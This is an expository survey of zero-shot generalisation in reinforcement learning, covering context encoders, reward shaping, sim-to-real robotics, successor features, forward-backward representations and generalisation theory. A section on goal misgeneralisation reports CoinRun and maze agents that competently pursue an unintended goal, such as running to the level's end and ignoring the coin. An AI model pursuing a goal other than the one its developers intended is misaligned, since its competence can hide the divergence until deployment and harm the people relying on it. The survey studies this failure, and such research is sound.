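An agent can avoid the compromise if it works out the hidden parameters as it acts. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) describes two ways to train such an agent. In both, a small encoder network compresses up to 20 recent transitions (state, action and next state) into two numbers, which the policy receives together with the current state. The numbers are zero at the start of a test episode because there are no transitions yet. The agent updates them after each step without changing the networks' weights.

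The usual approach first trains the encoder with a second network, which predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the encoder's two numbers. The second network can predict well only if those numbers carry information about the physics. The encoder is then frozen and the policy is trained. Ndir and colleagues instead train the encoder and policy together, so the encoder learns whatever helps the policy choose actions, even if it would not help predict the next state.

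Both versions were trained on a handful of parameter values per task and tested on others, with ten training runs each. Scores below are scaled so that 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent trained only on the default physics, both measured in the changed environment. They are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results to exclude outliers.

| Task and changed parameter | Interpolation, encoder trained separately | Interpolation, trained together | Extrapolation, encoder trained separately | Extrapolation, trained together |
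|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between steps | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Pendulum, length | 0.47 | 1.01 | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot), torso mass | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Joint training did better on three of the four tasks and worse on MountainCar. An agent with no training on varied physics scores 1 on this scale, and even the best results here are only slightly higher. On Pendulum, neither encoder beat a random agent outside the training range, though the test was severe, with lengths from 0.01 to 10 after training on 0.07 to 1.58.

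The value of context during training depended heavily on the task. In MountainCar, the engine power could be negative, which reverses the effect of the controls. An agent that could not see the power learned almost nothing. The area under its training curve was about 1,700, compared with 511,000 with joint training and 1.1 million for an agent that saw the true value. In Ant, the agent that saw the true torso mass did far worse than the one that did not.

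In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) added an encoder to Dreamer, an agent that trains inside its learned model of the environment. Their encoder also learns by predicting the next observation. They tested the agent on Ball-in-Cup, in which it swings a ball on a string into a cup. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and the test used values outside that range, from as low as 0.98 to as high as 19.6. The test also used strings as little as a fifth as long as the shortest one in training.

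Inside the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the best version of the encoder scored 0.37, compared with about 0.20 for Dreamer with domain randomisation and 0.28 for the better of two versions that received the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values may overfit to those they trained on. On a walking task with milder changes, the encoder's advantage over domain randomisation was only 4%. The best version of the encoder also differed between the two tasks, so anyone using it on a new task would have to find out which version to choose.

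Röder and colleagues also examined what the encoder had learned. They shifted the most influential of its eight output numbers and had Dreamer's model predict the ball's motion with no force on the cup. In the prediction, the ball swung faster and on a shorter string, so this number evidently carried information about both gravity and string length. That may be enough for control, but the experimenter could not read either parameter directly from the number.

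### Calculating experience from nearby physics

Both methods described so far need training data from many contexts. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) asked whether an agent could train in one context and calculate what would have happened in others. Their method, *context sample enhancement*, assumes that the experimenter knows, for example from the equations of motion, how the next state and reward change when the context changes slightly.

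Suppose an agent in training context c₀ takes action a in state s, reaches s′ and receives reward r. For a nearby context c₀ + Δc, the method replaces s′ and r with:

s̄′ = s′ + (∂T/∂c) Δc

r̄ = r + (∂R/∂c) Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂T/∂c) Δc

T is the function that gives the next state, R is the reward function, and the derivatives are evaluated at the recorded transition in context c₀. The reward has two corrections because the context can affect it directly and through the new next state.

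One of Chapman and colleagues' test environments becomes a simple example when reduced to one dimension. The next state is s′ = s + a + c, so c acts like a steady wind, and the reward is s′ × c. Let c₀ = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 0.2. The agent reaches 1.7 and receives 0.85. What would have happened with c = 0.6? Here ∂T/∂c = 1, ∂R/∂c = s′ = 1.7 and ∂R/∂s′ = c₀ = 0.5. With Δc = 0.1:

s̄′ = 1.7 + 0.1 = 1.8

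r̄ = 0.85 + 1.7 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.07

The true reward is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the error is 0.01. For c = 1, the method gives 1.95 and the true reward is 2.20, an error of 0.25. Moving five times as far from the training context makes the error 25 times as large. Chapman and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error in Q-values similarly grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀.

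During training, the algorithm draws a stored transition, picks a small random Δc, calculates the new values and updates the agent as if it had been in context c₀ + Δc. The context is part of the agent's input. This resembles image augmentation, which alters the pictures an agent trains on, but here the changes follow the physics.

Chapman and colleagues compared context sample enhancement with ordinary SAC and with domain randomisation around the training context, training ten policies with each method. On a version of Pendulum with a variable target position, context sample enhancement and domain randomisation both consistently beat ordinary SAC as gravity changed. Context sample enhancement did about as well as domain randomisation, although it used data from only one context. Their experiments with larger simulated robots changed the goal but not the physics, so they do not show whether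 the method copes with a heavier or more slippery robot.

The method assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the agent can observe the context, and that small changes in the context have smooth effects. Walking often violates the last assumption, because a foot may grip at one friction value and slip at a slightly lower one. Near such a threshold, a derivative measured while the foot grips gives a wrong prediction of what happens when it slips.

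### Tuning the reward on other environments

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can train an agent in one environment and test it in others, but sees only the total score from the tests. For instance, a client might let the agent probe a copy of the client's computer network for weaknesses without revealing what happened. Domain randomisation cannot use the test environments for training because it needs to record the states and actions.

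GERS adds a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions to the original training reward. An evolutionary search proposes 60 sets of weights per round. For each set, PPO briefly trains a policy with the altered reward in the single training environment, and the search then scores that policy by its original reward in 25 validation environments. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search uses the scores to propose new weights. It runs for up to 100 rounds.

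Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, they scaled two physical parameters, such as mass, friction or gravity, by factors between 0.1 and 3. They trained the plain PPO agents only in the default environment, and the domain randomisation agents in that environment and all 25 validation environments. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five trials, each with 100 new test environments.

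| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS beat plain PPO on every task. It beat domain randomisation on two tasks and lost to it on two. It usually still did well when one parameter was scaled beyond 3, but its performance dropped sharply when both were far outside the range.

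The altered reward may not have caused the improvement. A full search trains 6,000 policies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score. Selecting from so many policies could improve the test score even if the reward never changed, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The search also used about 490 million training steps after an initial 30 million, while domain randomisation used 50 million. On this evidence, a developer who can record what happens in the validation environments has little reason to choose GERS.

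### A learned model that fails before the physics changes

An agent with a learned model of its environment may be able to reuse what it knows about how things move when conditions change. *Before We Adapt* tested this in an easy case. Its agents trained for 100,000 steps in one room of a grid world, then predicted the results of their actions in other rooms with their models frozen. The paper calls this a change of "physical context", but only the room's location and layout changed. The rules of motion stayed the same, so "forward" still moved the agent one square unless something blocked it.

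The researchers trained six copies each of two kinds of model, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, for every type of observation. Models that received the agent's coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially when the coordinates lay outside the training range. Models that received the distances to the nearest obstacles remained much more accurate, and models that received both fell in between. The coordinate-based models also got worse when the researchers moved the training room 26 or 39 squares to the side without changing anything inside it.

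So a model can fail to transfer because of how it represents a familiar situation. It has learned what "forward" does at certain coordinates, but not that the same rule applies everywhere. Using distances instead avoids this problem by design, but a camera image would rarely separate useful from irrelevant information so neatly. The study measured prediction errors, which do not translate directly into lost reward, and it did not test a change in gravity or friction. But if a model mispredicts a move in an identical room elsewhere, it is hard to attribute its errors under new physics to the physics alone.

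### From simulation to hardware

In simulation, an experimenter can change one physical parameter, such as gravity, and keep everything else fixed. A real robot differs from its simulator in friction, mass, motor response, sensor noise and delays all at once, and nobody knows the exact values. A hardware test can therefore show that a policy copes with all these differences together, but usually not which one caused a failure. Hardware tests also tend to involve one robot, one task and few trials.

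OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained an agent entirely in simulation to turn the cube's faces with a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with humanlike fingers. A conventional algorithm worked out which turns would solve the cube. Training used *automatic domain randomisation*, which starts with a single environment and widens a parameter's range when the agent does well at the edge of that range. The parameters included the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, and the appearance of the scene.

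On the real hand, the best policy got through half of a difficult sequence of 43 moves in six of ten trials, and through the whole sequence in two. A policy trained with manually set ranges never got halfway. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the system got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished. The policy had a memory, and its behaviour changed during a trial as it gathered information about the real hand and cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* interprets this as a form of learning that emerged from training on so many environments. It is similar to context inference, but without a separately trained encoder.

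Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for four-legged robots, trains a policy and a separate encoder in simulation, with randomised friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. The policy first learns to walk with access to a compressed description of the true conditions. The encoder then learns to estimate that description from the last half-second of movements and commands. The real robot uses only the estimate. In its developers' trials, it walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement debris and pebbles, and in 70% on steps down a hiking trail. It had never trained on stairs or sinking ground.

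The racing drone Swift, which researchers at the University of Zurich presented in 2023, relied more on measurements from real flights than on training across a wide range of simulated conditions. The team trained a policy in simulation, flew it on the real drone, and recorded where the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In its ten losses, it collided with its opponent four times, hit a gate twice and was slower four times. Its policy was specific to that track. Unlike the human pilots, it had not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could have disrupted the vision system that located the gates.

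## Tests with changed rewards and goals

Researchers can also keep the dynamics fixed and change the reward function between training and test. This changes the agent's task, whereas giving a robot hand a heavier cube does not. The test measures different things depending on whether the agent is told about the change. An agent that receives the new reward or goal can try to reuse what it has learned about the environment. Without that information, it can only keep pursuing the goal it learned in training, and its behaviour shows which goal that was.

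### Successor features

A Q-value is of little use once the reward changes, because it mixes up where a policy leads with what those places are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart. They describe each move by a list of numbers, its features φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

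A new task is then just a new set of weights w. Since the return is a sum of rewards, the weights factor out of the Q-value too:

Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a)w₁ + ψ₂(s, a)w₂ + …

Here ψ₁ is the discounted total of the first feature that the agent collects under the policy after taking action a in state s. These totals, called *successor features*, do not depend on the weights. An agent can learn them the same way it learns Q-values, with a feature in place of the reward.

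The five-square corridor again serves as an example, with γ = 0.9. The first feature is 1 when the agent enters the bottom square, and the second is 1 when it enters the top square. The agent has stored the totals for two policies, "always down" and "always up".

| Square | Totals, always down | Totals, always up | Values with weights (1, 0.5): down, up | Values with weights (1, 0.9): down, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
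| 1 | (0.81, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.81, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.90 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.81 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 1.00, 0.41 | 1.00, 0.73 |

If the top prize is worth half the bottom one, "always down" is better from every square. If it is worth 0.9, "always up" is better from square 1, where the top prize is one step away. The agent calculates this by multiplying and adding, without training on the new reward.

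The agent can also combine its stored policies through *generalised policy improvement*. It looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest. With weights (1, 0.9), it goes up from square 1 and down from the other two, which neither stored policy does. With weights (−1, −1), both exits give a reward of −1, yet both stored policies still walk straight out. In square 1, stepping up is worth −1, but stepping down is worth −0.81 because it postpones the loss. The agent therefore turns back before each exit and never leaves, which is the best it can do.

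Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored one. They also limit how far it can fall short of the optimal policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε)

φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector and ε is the error in the stored values. The bound can be very loose. "Always down" is optimal for weights (1, 0), which are 0.9 away from (1, 0.9), so the formula allows a loss of 18 in a corridor where no return exceeds 1. The actual loss is zero.

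In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up or avoiding three kinds of object whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, successor features more than doubled the average return of a method that reuses old policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. These agents kept learning after each change. A second experiment came closer to a zero-shot test. As a simulated arm trained on four of 12 target positions, it also got better at reaching the other eight. But the researchers had used the distances to all 12 targets as its features, so its representation already included the test goals.

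The method depends heavily on the choice of features. In the corridor, no weights on the two exit features can represent a prize in square 2. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, but the agent still needs features relevant to the new task.

### Forward-backward representations

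Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a way to learn the features and the totals together. They start from M(s, a, s′), the discounted number of times a policy will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s. Multiplying M by the reward in each s′ and adding up the results gives the Q-value for any reward. A full table of M would be far too large for most environments, so two neural networks approximate it, each producing a list of d numbers:

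M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] ρ(s′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them, and ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data. F is the forward representation and B the backward one. The list z stands for a task, and the policy for z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. Training uses no rewards at all. When someone later supplies a reward function r, the agent computes

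z = average of r(s)B(s) over the training data

and follows the policy for that z. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward.

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) compared the forward-backward method with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, jump or flip. The agents learned from fixed datasets without rewards. They then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards or, in a maze, the position of the goal, and had to act without further training. Forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm that trained on the same data with the task's rewards. The best successor features, which reflect how states connect to one another, reached 74%.

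The maze shows why features are hard to choose. The agent's coordinates describe its position perfectly, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going further in some direction, not stopping at a particular point. On a ring with any number of states, by contrast, the sine and cosine of the position are enough to define a reward for reaching any given state.

Researchers call this problem "zero-shot reinforcement learning", although the environment stays the same and only the reward is new. Most also train their agents on reward-free or fixed data. Touati and colleagues did so deliberately, to separate learning from exploration, so their results are weak evidence about agents that must gather their own experience. An exception is *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025), where the agent explores where its predictions are uncertain. Gaps in fixed data can be serious.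 In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every "left" move from a maze dataset. The forward-backward agent overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither of two goals, while a version that lowers the value of missing moves reached both.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that a single representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state–action pairs to be exact for all rewards. With fewer, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of one representation for all rewards as an advantage over successor features, which cover only weighted sums of their features. Touati and colleagues think the difference is smaller than it looks, because a representation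 with d numbers guarantees an optimal policy only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. They used 50 numbers for the robots and 100 for the maze.

Training is also difficult because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues found that, even in an environment with only three states, the method had not reached the exact solution after 100,000 updates. Their simpler version learns M only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged, and it beat the original in eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks, most clearly on a four-legged robot (645 against 246). On a two-legged walker it scored 379, compared with 400 for the original and 619 for a different earlier method. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because published results on these benchmarks were inconsistent, so the figure of 81% is best read as one favourable result.

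### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the agent must infer its goal from the reward for touching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always against the wall at the far right. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

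Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. An agent that falls into the first pit shows a failure of capability instead.

The test score alone does not show whether an agent learned to get the coin or to run right, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The trained agent's greater skill at staying alive could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues calculated their own baseline by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on their behaviour.

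When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and they missed it even less when more levels were randomised. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

In a maze game, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training, and agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another version, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time.

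Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's value function, the part of PPO that estimates future return. It gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The value function had learned to associate reward with the wall, but the policy had learned to go right, so inspecting the value function would have been misleading about what the agent would do.

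### How the wrong goal earns a perfect score

Two CoinRun agents could be trained with different rewards, one getting ten points for touching the coin and the other ten points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at that end, both rewards arrive at the same moment in every episode. PPO calculates its advantages from the rewards, so given the same experience it would make the same updates to both agents, even with millions more levels of this kind.

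The agent then learns whichever rule its network and training algorithm favour. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that are simpler to recognise or achieved more often. In their game Keys and Chests, the agent needs keys to open chests but earns points only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

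Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal is partly an interpretation. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if it is heading for some goal or if it is merely reacting to its surroundings. On artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour above 0.999 for a path leading to the goal's old position and at 0.07 for random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's behaviour when the coin and the wall change.

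### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history is enough to predict its goals. They trained 298 agents in small mazes where the goal was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, sometimes with a worthless second object in the maze. Each agent then played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

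The agents' choices followed a surprisingly consistent ranking, given that training had not taught them to rank objects. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favourite in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. For example, after training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the agent's preference for red.

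To predict such preferences, Brown and Young simulate training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simulation, an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. Training raises the value of the goal, and some of the increase spills over to similar features. A table fitted to the behaviour of many agents determines how much. When all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29%.

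On the data used for fitting, the method picked the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. For new training histories, they report an error score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.37. The method scored 0.15 on histories left out of the fitting, and 0.19 on agents with two goals when it was fitted only to agents with one.

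The method was much less successful at capturing the effects of training order. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's preferences considerably, but a version of the method that ignored order was almost as accurate overall. The study also used only one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per history. The predictions were also limited to features the researchers chose to list. Using a list of colours and shapes, they could not have predicted that CoinRun agents would prefer the right-hand side to the coin, because the list does not include position.

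### Can an agent be wrong about a goal it never had to distinguish?

One objection is that the CoinRun agent made no mistake, because its training levels fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. Langosco and colleagues largely accept the premise, writing that when the training data does not determine the goal, misgeneralisation is unavoidable unless the algorithm happens to favour the intended one.

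They reply that the failure matters whoever is to blame. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one, and its developers may see no sign of trouble before they deploy it. The objection also does not cover their maze with the enlarged cheese region, where the training data did distinguish the cheese from the corner but the agents still used location.

The objection is right about the original CoinRun experiment, where "wrong" can only mean "not what the designers intended". But to avoid the problem, developers would have to notice every such coincidence in their own training environments. Randomising the positions of 2% of the coins is an easy remedy for someone who already suspects that position matters. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after further reward-free training on the test levels, but that is no longer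 a zero-shot test.

### Are changed rewards still under-tested?

In 2021, Kirk and colleagues called reward variation underexplored and recommended building benchmarks for it. The situation has since improved for agents that are given their new goal. Zheng and colleagues used two existing suites, ExORL and OGBench, with four or five tasks in each environment, and other projects train agents across very large spaces of goals. But the two suites test new rewards only in familiar environments, not in new levels.

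The judgement still seems to hold for goals that the agent has to infer. Langosco and colleagues had to modify Procgen games, and five years later Brown and Young built their own mazes. Brown and Young also say that existing research on generalisation in reinforcement learning mostly concerns what agents can do rather than what they value.

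## Theory: why good training scores do not guarantee good test scores

Agents can fail on new levels even when the goal, rules and level generator are the same as in training. In supervised learning, a model that fits enough training examples usually does well on new examples from the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that this reasoning does not apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent acts many times in the same unfamiliar environment and can keep repeating the same mistake.

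### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues built a game as close as possible to image classification. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of an item of clothing and has to choose its label from ten options. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to label pictures, using 10,000 training pictures. The best policy on those pictures is to name the right label at once, and the network learned to give one fixed label for each picture. When that label was wrong for a new picture, the agent repeated it until time ran out.

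Suppose that, given the training pictures, a new picture has a probability of 0.64 of being a coat, 0.16 a pullover, 0.16 a shirt and 0.04 a dress (these numbers are invented).

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| "Coat" every time | −7.2 |
| "Coat", then random guesses among all ten labels | −3.2 |
| Coat, pullover, shirt, dress, in that order | −0.6 |

The first policy loses 20 points in 36% of cases. The last policy loses one point if the item is a pullover, two if it is a shirt and three if it is a dress. All three policies make the same first guess, so they are equally accurate as classifiers and would earn the same return if the episode ended after one guess. When Ghosh and colleagues compared the three approaches in the real game, all three did equally well in training, but the agent that repeated its guess did worst on new pictures.

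### The epistemic POMDP

The picture determines the label, but the agent does not fully know the rule that connects pictures to labels. Ghosh and colleagues model this with a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state.

After training, many different MDPs are still consistent with the agent's experience, because they differ only on images it hasn't seen. Ghosh and colleagues model each test episode as starting with a random draw of one of these MDPs, weighted by how plausible it is given the training evidence. The agent never observes which MDP was drawn, and it stays fixed until the episode ends. They call this model the *epistemic POMDP*, after epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. They prove that a policy's average return in it equals its expected test return, provided the agent's initial beliefs match the distribution that the true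 environment comes from. The best test policy is therefore the solution to a partially observed problem, even though the game's state is fully visible.

Another of their examples is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map is the better choice only if the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly. With enough training zoos it will read them that well, but with few it may learn the worse strategy because it has the better training score.

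A policy can even be optimal in almost every plausible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of environments and −199 in the rest, while not pressing gives 0. Always pressing is optimal with 99% probability, but it averages −1 per step. Pressing at random half the time averages −0.5.

### Why a policy without memory may need to act randomly

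An agent without memory cannot work through a list of labels, because it does not know which ones it has tried. It can still avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. If it names the true label y with probability π(y) at each attempt, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. Write p(y) for the probability that y is the true label. With no limit on guesses, the expected number of wrong guesses is:

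sum over labels y of p(y)/π(y), minus 1

If the policy gives zero probability to some plausible label, the sum is infinite, so the best policy cannot be deterministic. Moving a small amount of probability δ from label i to label j raises the sum by about δp(i)/π(i)² and lowers it by about δp(j)/π(j)². At the best policy, no such move lowers the sum, so p(y)/π(y)² is the same for every label y, and π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y).

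For the coat picture, the square roots of the label probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agent should name the four labels with probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. It then makes 2.24 wrong guesses on average. If it named each label with the probability that the label is right, it would average 3.

It also matters where the agent acts randomly, as Ghosh and colleagues prove with a branching maze. Suppose the maze has ten forks in a row, the prize is at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path, and the agent returns to the start after each failure. The best policy without memory chooses left or right with equal probability at the first fork and then keeps turning the same way, so half its attempts succeed. If it takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, only 19% succeed. If it chooses with equal probability at every fork, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. Standard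 training often includes a bonus for random behaviour in all states, regardless of where the agent is uncertain.

### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), uses disagreement among several policies as a sign of uncertainty. It samples four sets of levels from the training levels with replacement, so each set repeats some levels and leaves out others, and trains one PPO policy on each set.

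To choose an action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the only actions are left and right. If all four policies go left with probability 0.9, so does the combination. If three go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combination goes left with probability 0.5, whereas a plain average would go left with probability 0.7. During training, a penalty pulls each policy towards the combination.

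LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it on a fourth, BigFish. All four games have large known gaps between training and test scores, and the tests used 200 training levels and five runs. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

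Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, later evaluated LEEP on all 16 games. Its average test return was higher than PPO's on three and lower on 13, though some of the differences were small. These are the returns for five of the games:

| Game | PPO, training | LEEP, training | PPO, test | LEEP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
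| Heist | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 5.3 | 24.9 | 3.2 |

LEEP barely learned the training levels in Miner and StarPilot, perhaps partly because it splits its experience among four policies, while PPO uses all of it to train one. Its low test scores in these games are therefore not evidence against the theory, but they are a good reason not to use LEEP as a general replacement for PPO.

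### How similar do environments have to be?

An agent's uncertainty would matter less if all the environments were nearly the same. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked what kind of similarity makes it possible to find a good general policy efficiently. They measure efficiency by the number of queries, where one query means trying one action in one state.

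An obvious measure of similarity between two environments is their largest difference, over all states and actions, in reward (ξ_r) and in transition probabilities (ξ_tr). If an episode lasts H steps and its total reward is at most 1, the classical Simulation Lemma bounds the difference in a policy's return between the two environments by H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). Over 100 steps, a reward difference of 0.001 per step changes the return by at most 0.1. For a difference of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the entire range of returns, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

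Malik and colleagues prove that learning a general policy can be intractable once environments differ by about 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This holds even under *Weak Proximity*, a condition in which a single policy is also near-optimal from the start state of every environment. In their worst case, the agent can try any action in any state and can easily solve each environment separately. It may still need on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to find a good general policy, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the length of the state description. Two actions and 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ possible paths. Small differences in reward make it hard to find the one path that works everywhere, and the easily found solutions to one environment do not carry over to the rest. The same bound holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities differ slightly.

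*Strong Proximity* requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, including states it would never reach itself. If the environments also share deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm works. At each step, it samples many environments, estimates the best return still available after each action, and picks the action with the highest average. This average can be misleading under Weak Proximity, because each environment's best continuation may require a different policy, but under Strong Proximity the shared policy is near-optimal in all of them.

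The number of environments this takes is polynomial but large. For 50 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about two million sampled environments per step. Malik and colleagues describe the result as far removed from practice.

Transfer also does not require similar environments. In *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct environments that differ as much as possible in a state the policy never visits, so the policy gets the same return in all of them. They also show that transfer can depend on direction, which no symmetric measure of distance between environments can capture. Suppose two destinations give rewards of 10 and 0 in one environment, and 5 and 8 in another. An agent trained in the first environment learns to go to the first destination, and its return falls from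 10 to 5 when it moves to the second environment. An agent trained in the second environment learns to go to the second destination, and its return falls from 8 to 0 when it moves to the first.

### Near-optimal on average

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that no training method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in each test environment without interaction there. Their proof uses environments in which opposite actions are best. But an agent can learn to do nearly as well, on average across environments, as the best single policy. This takes on the order of (log N)/ε² training environments, where ε is the permitted error and N measures how many distinct policies the agent could learn. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as many environments. If the policy can behave independently in every state, log N grows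 with the number of states, which is so large for Procgen's colour images that the formula gives no useful number.

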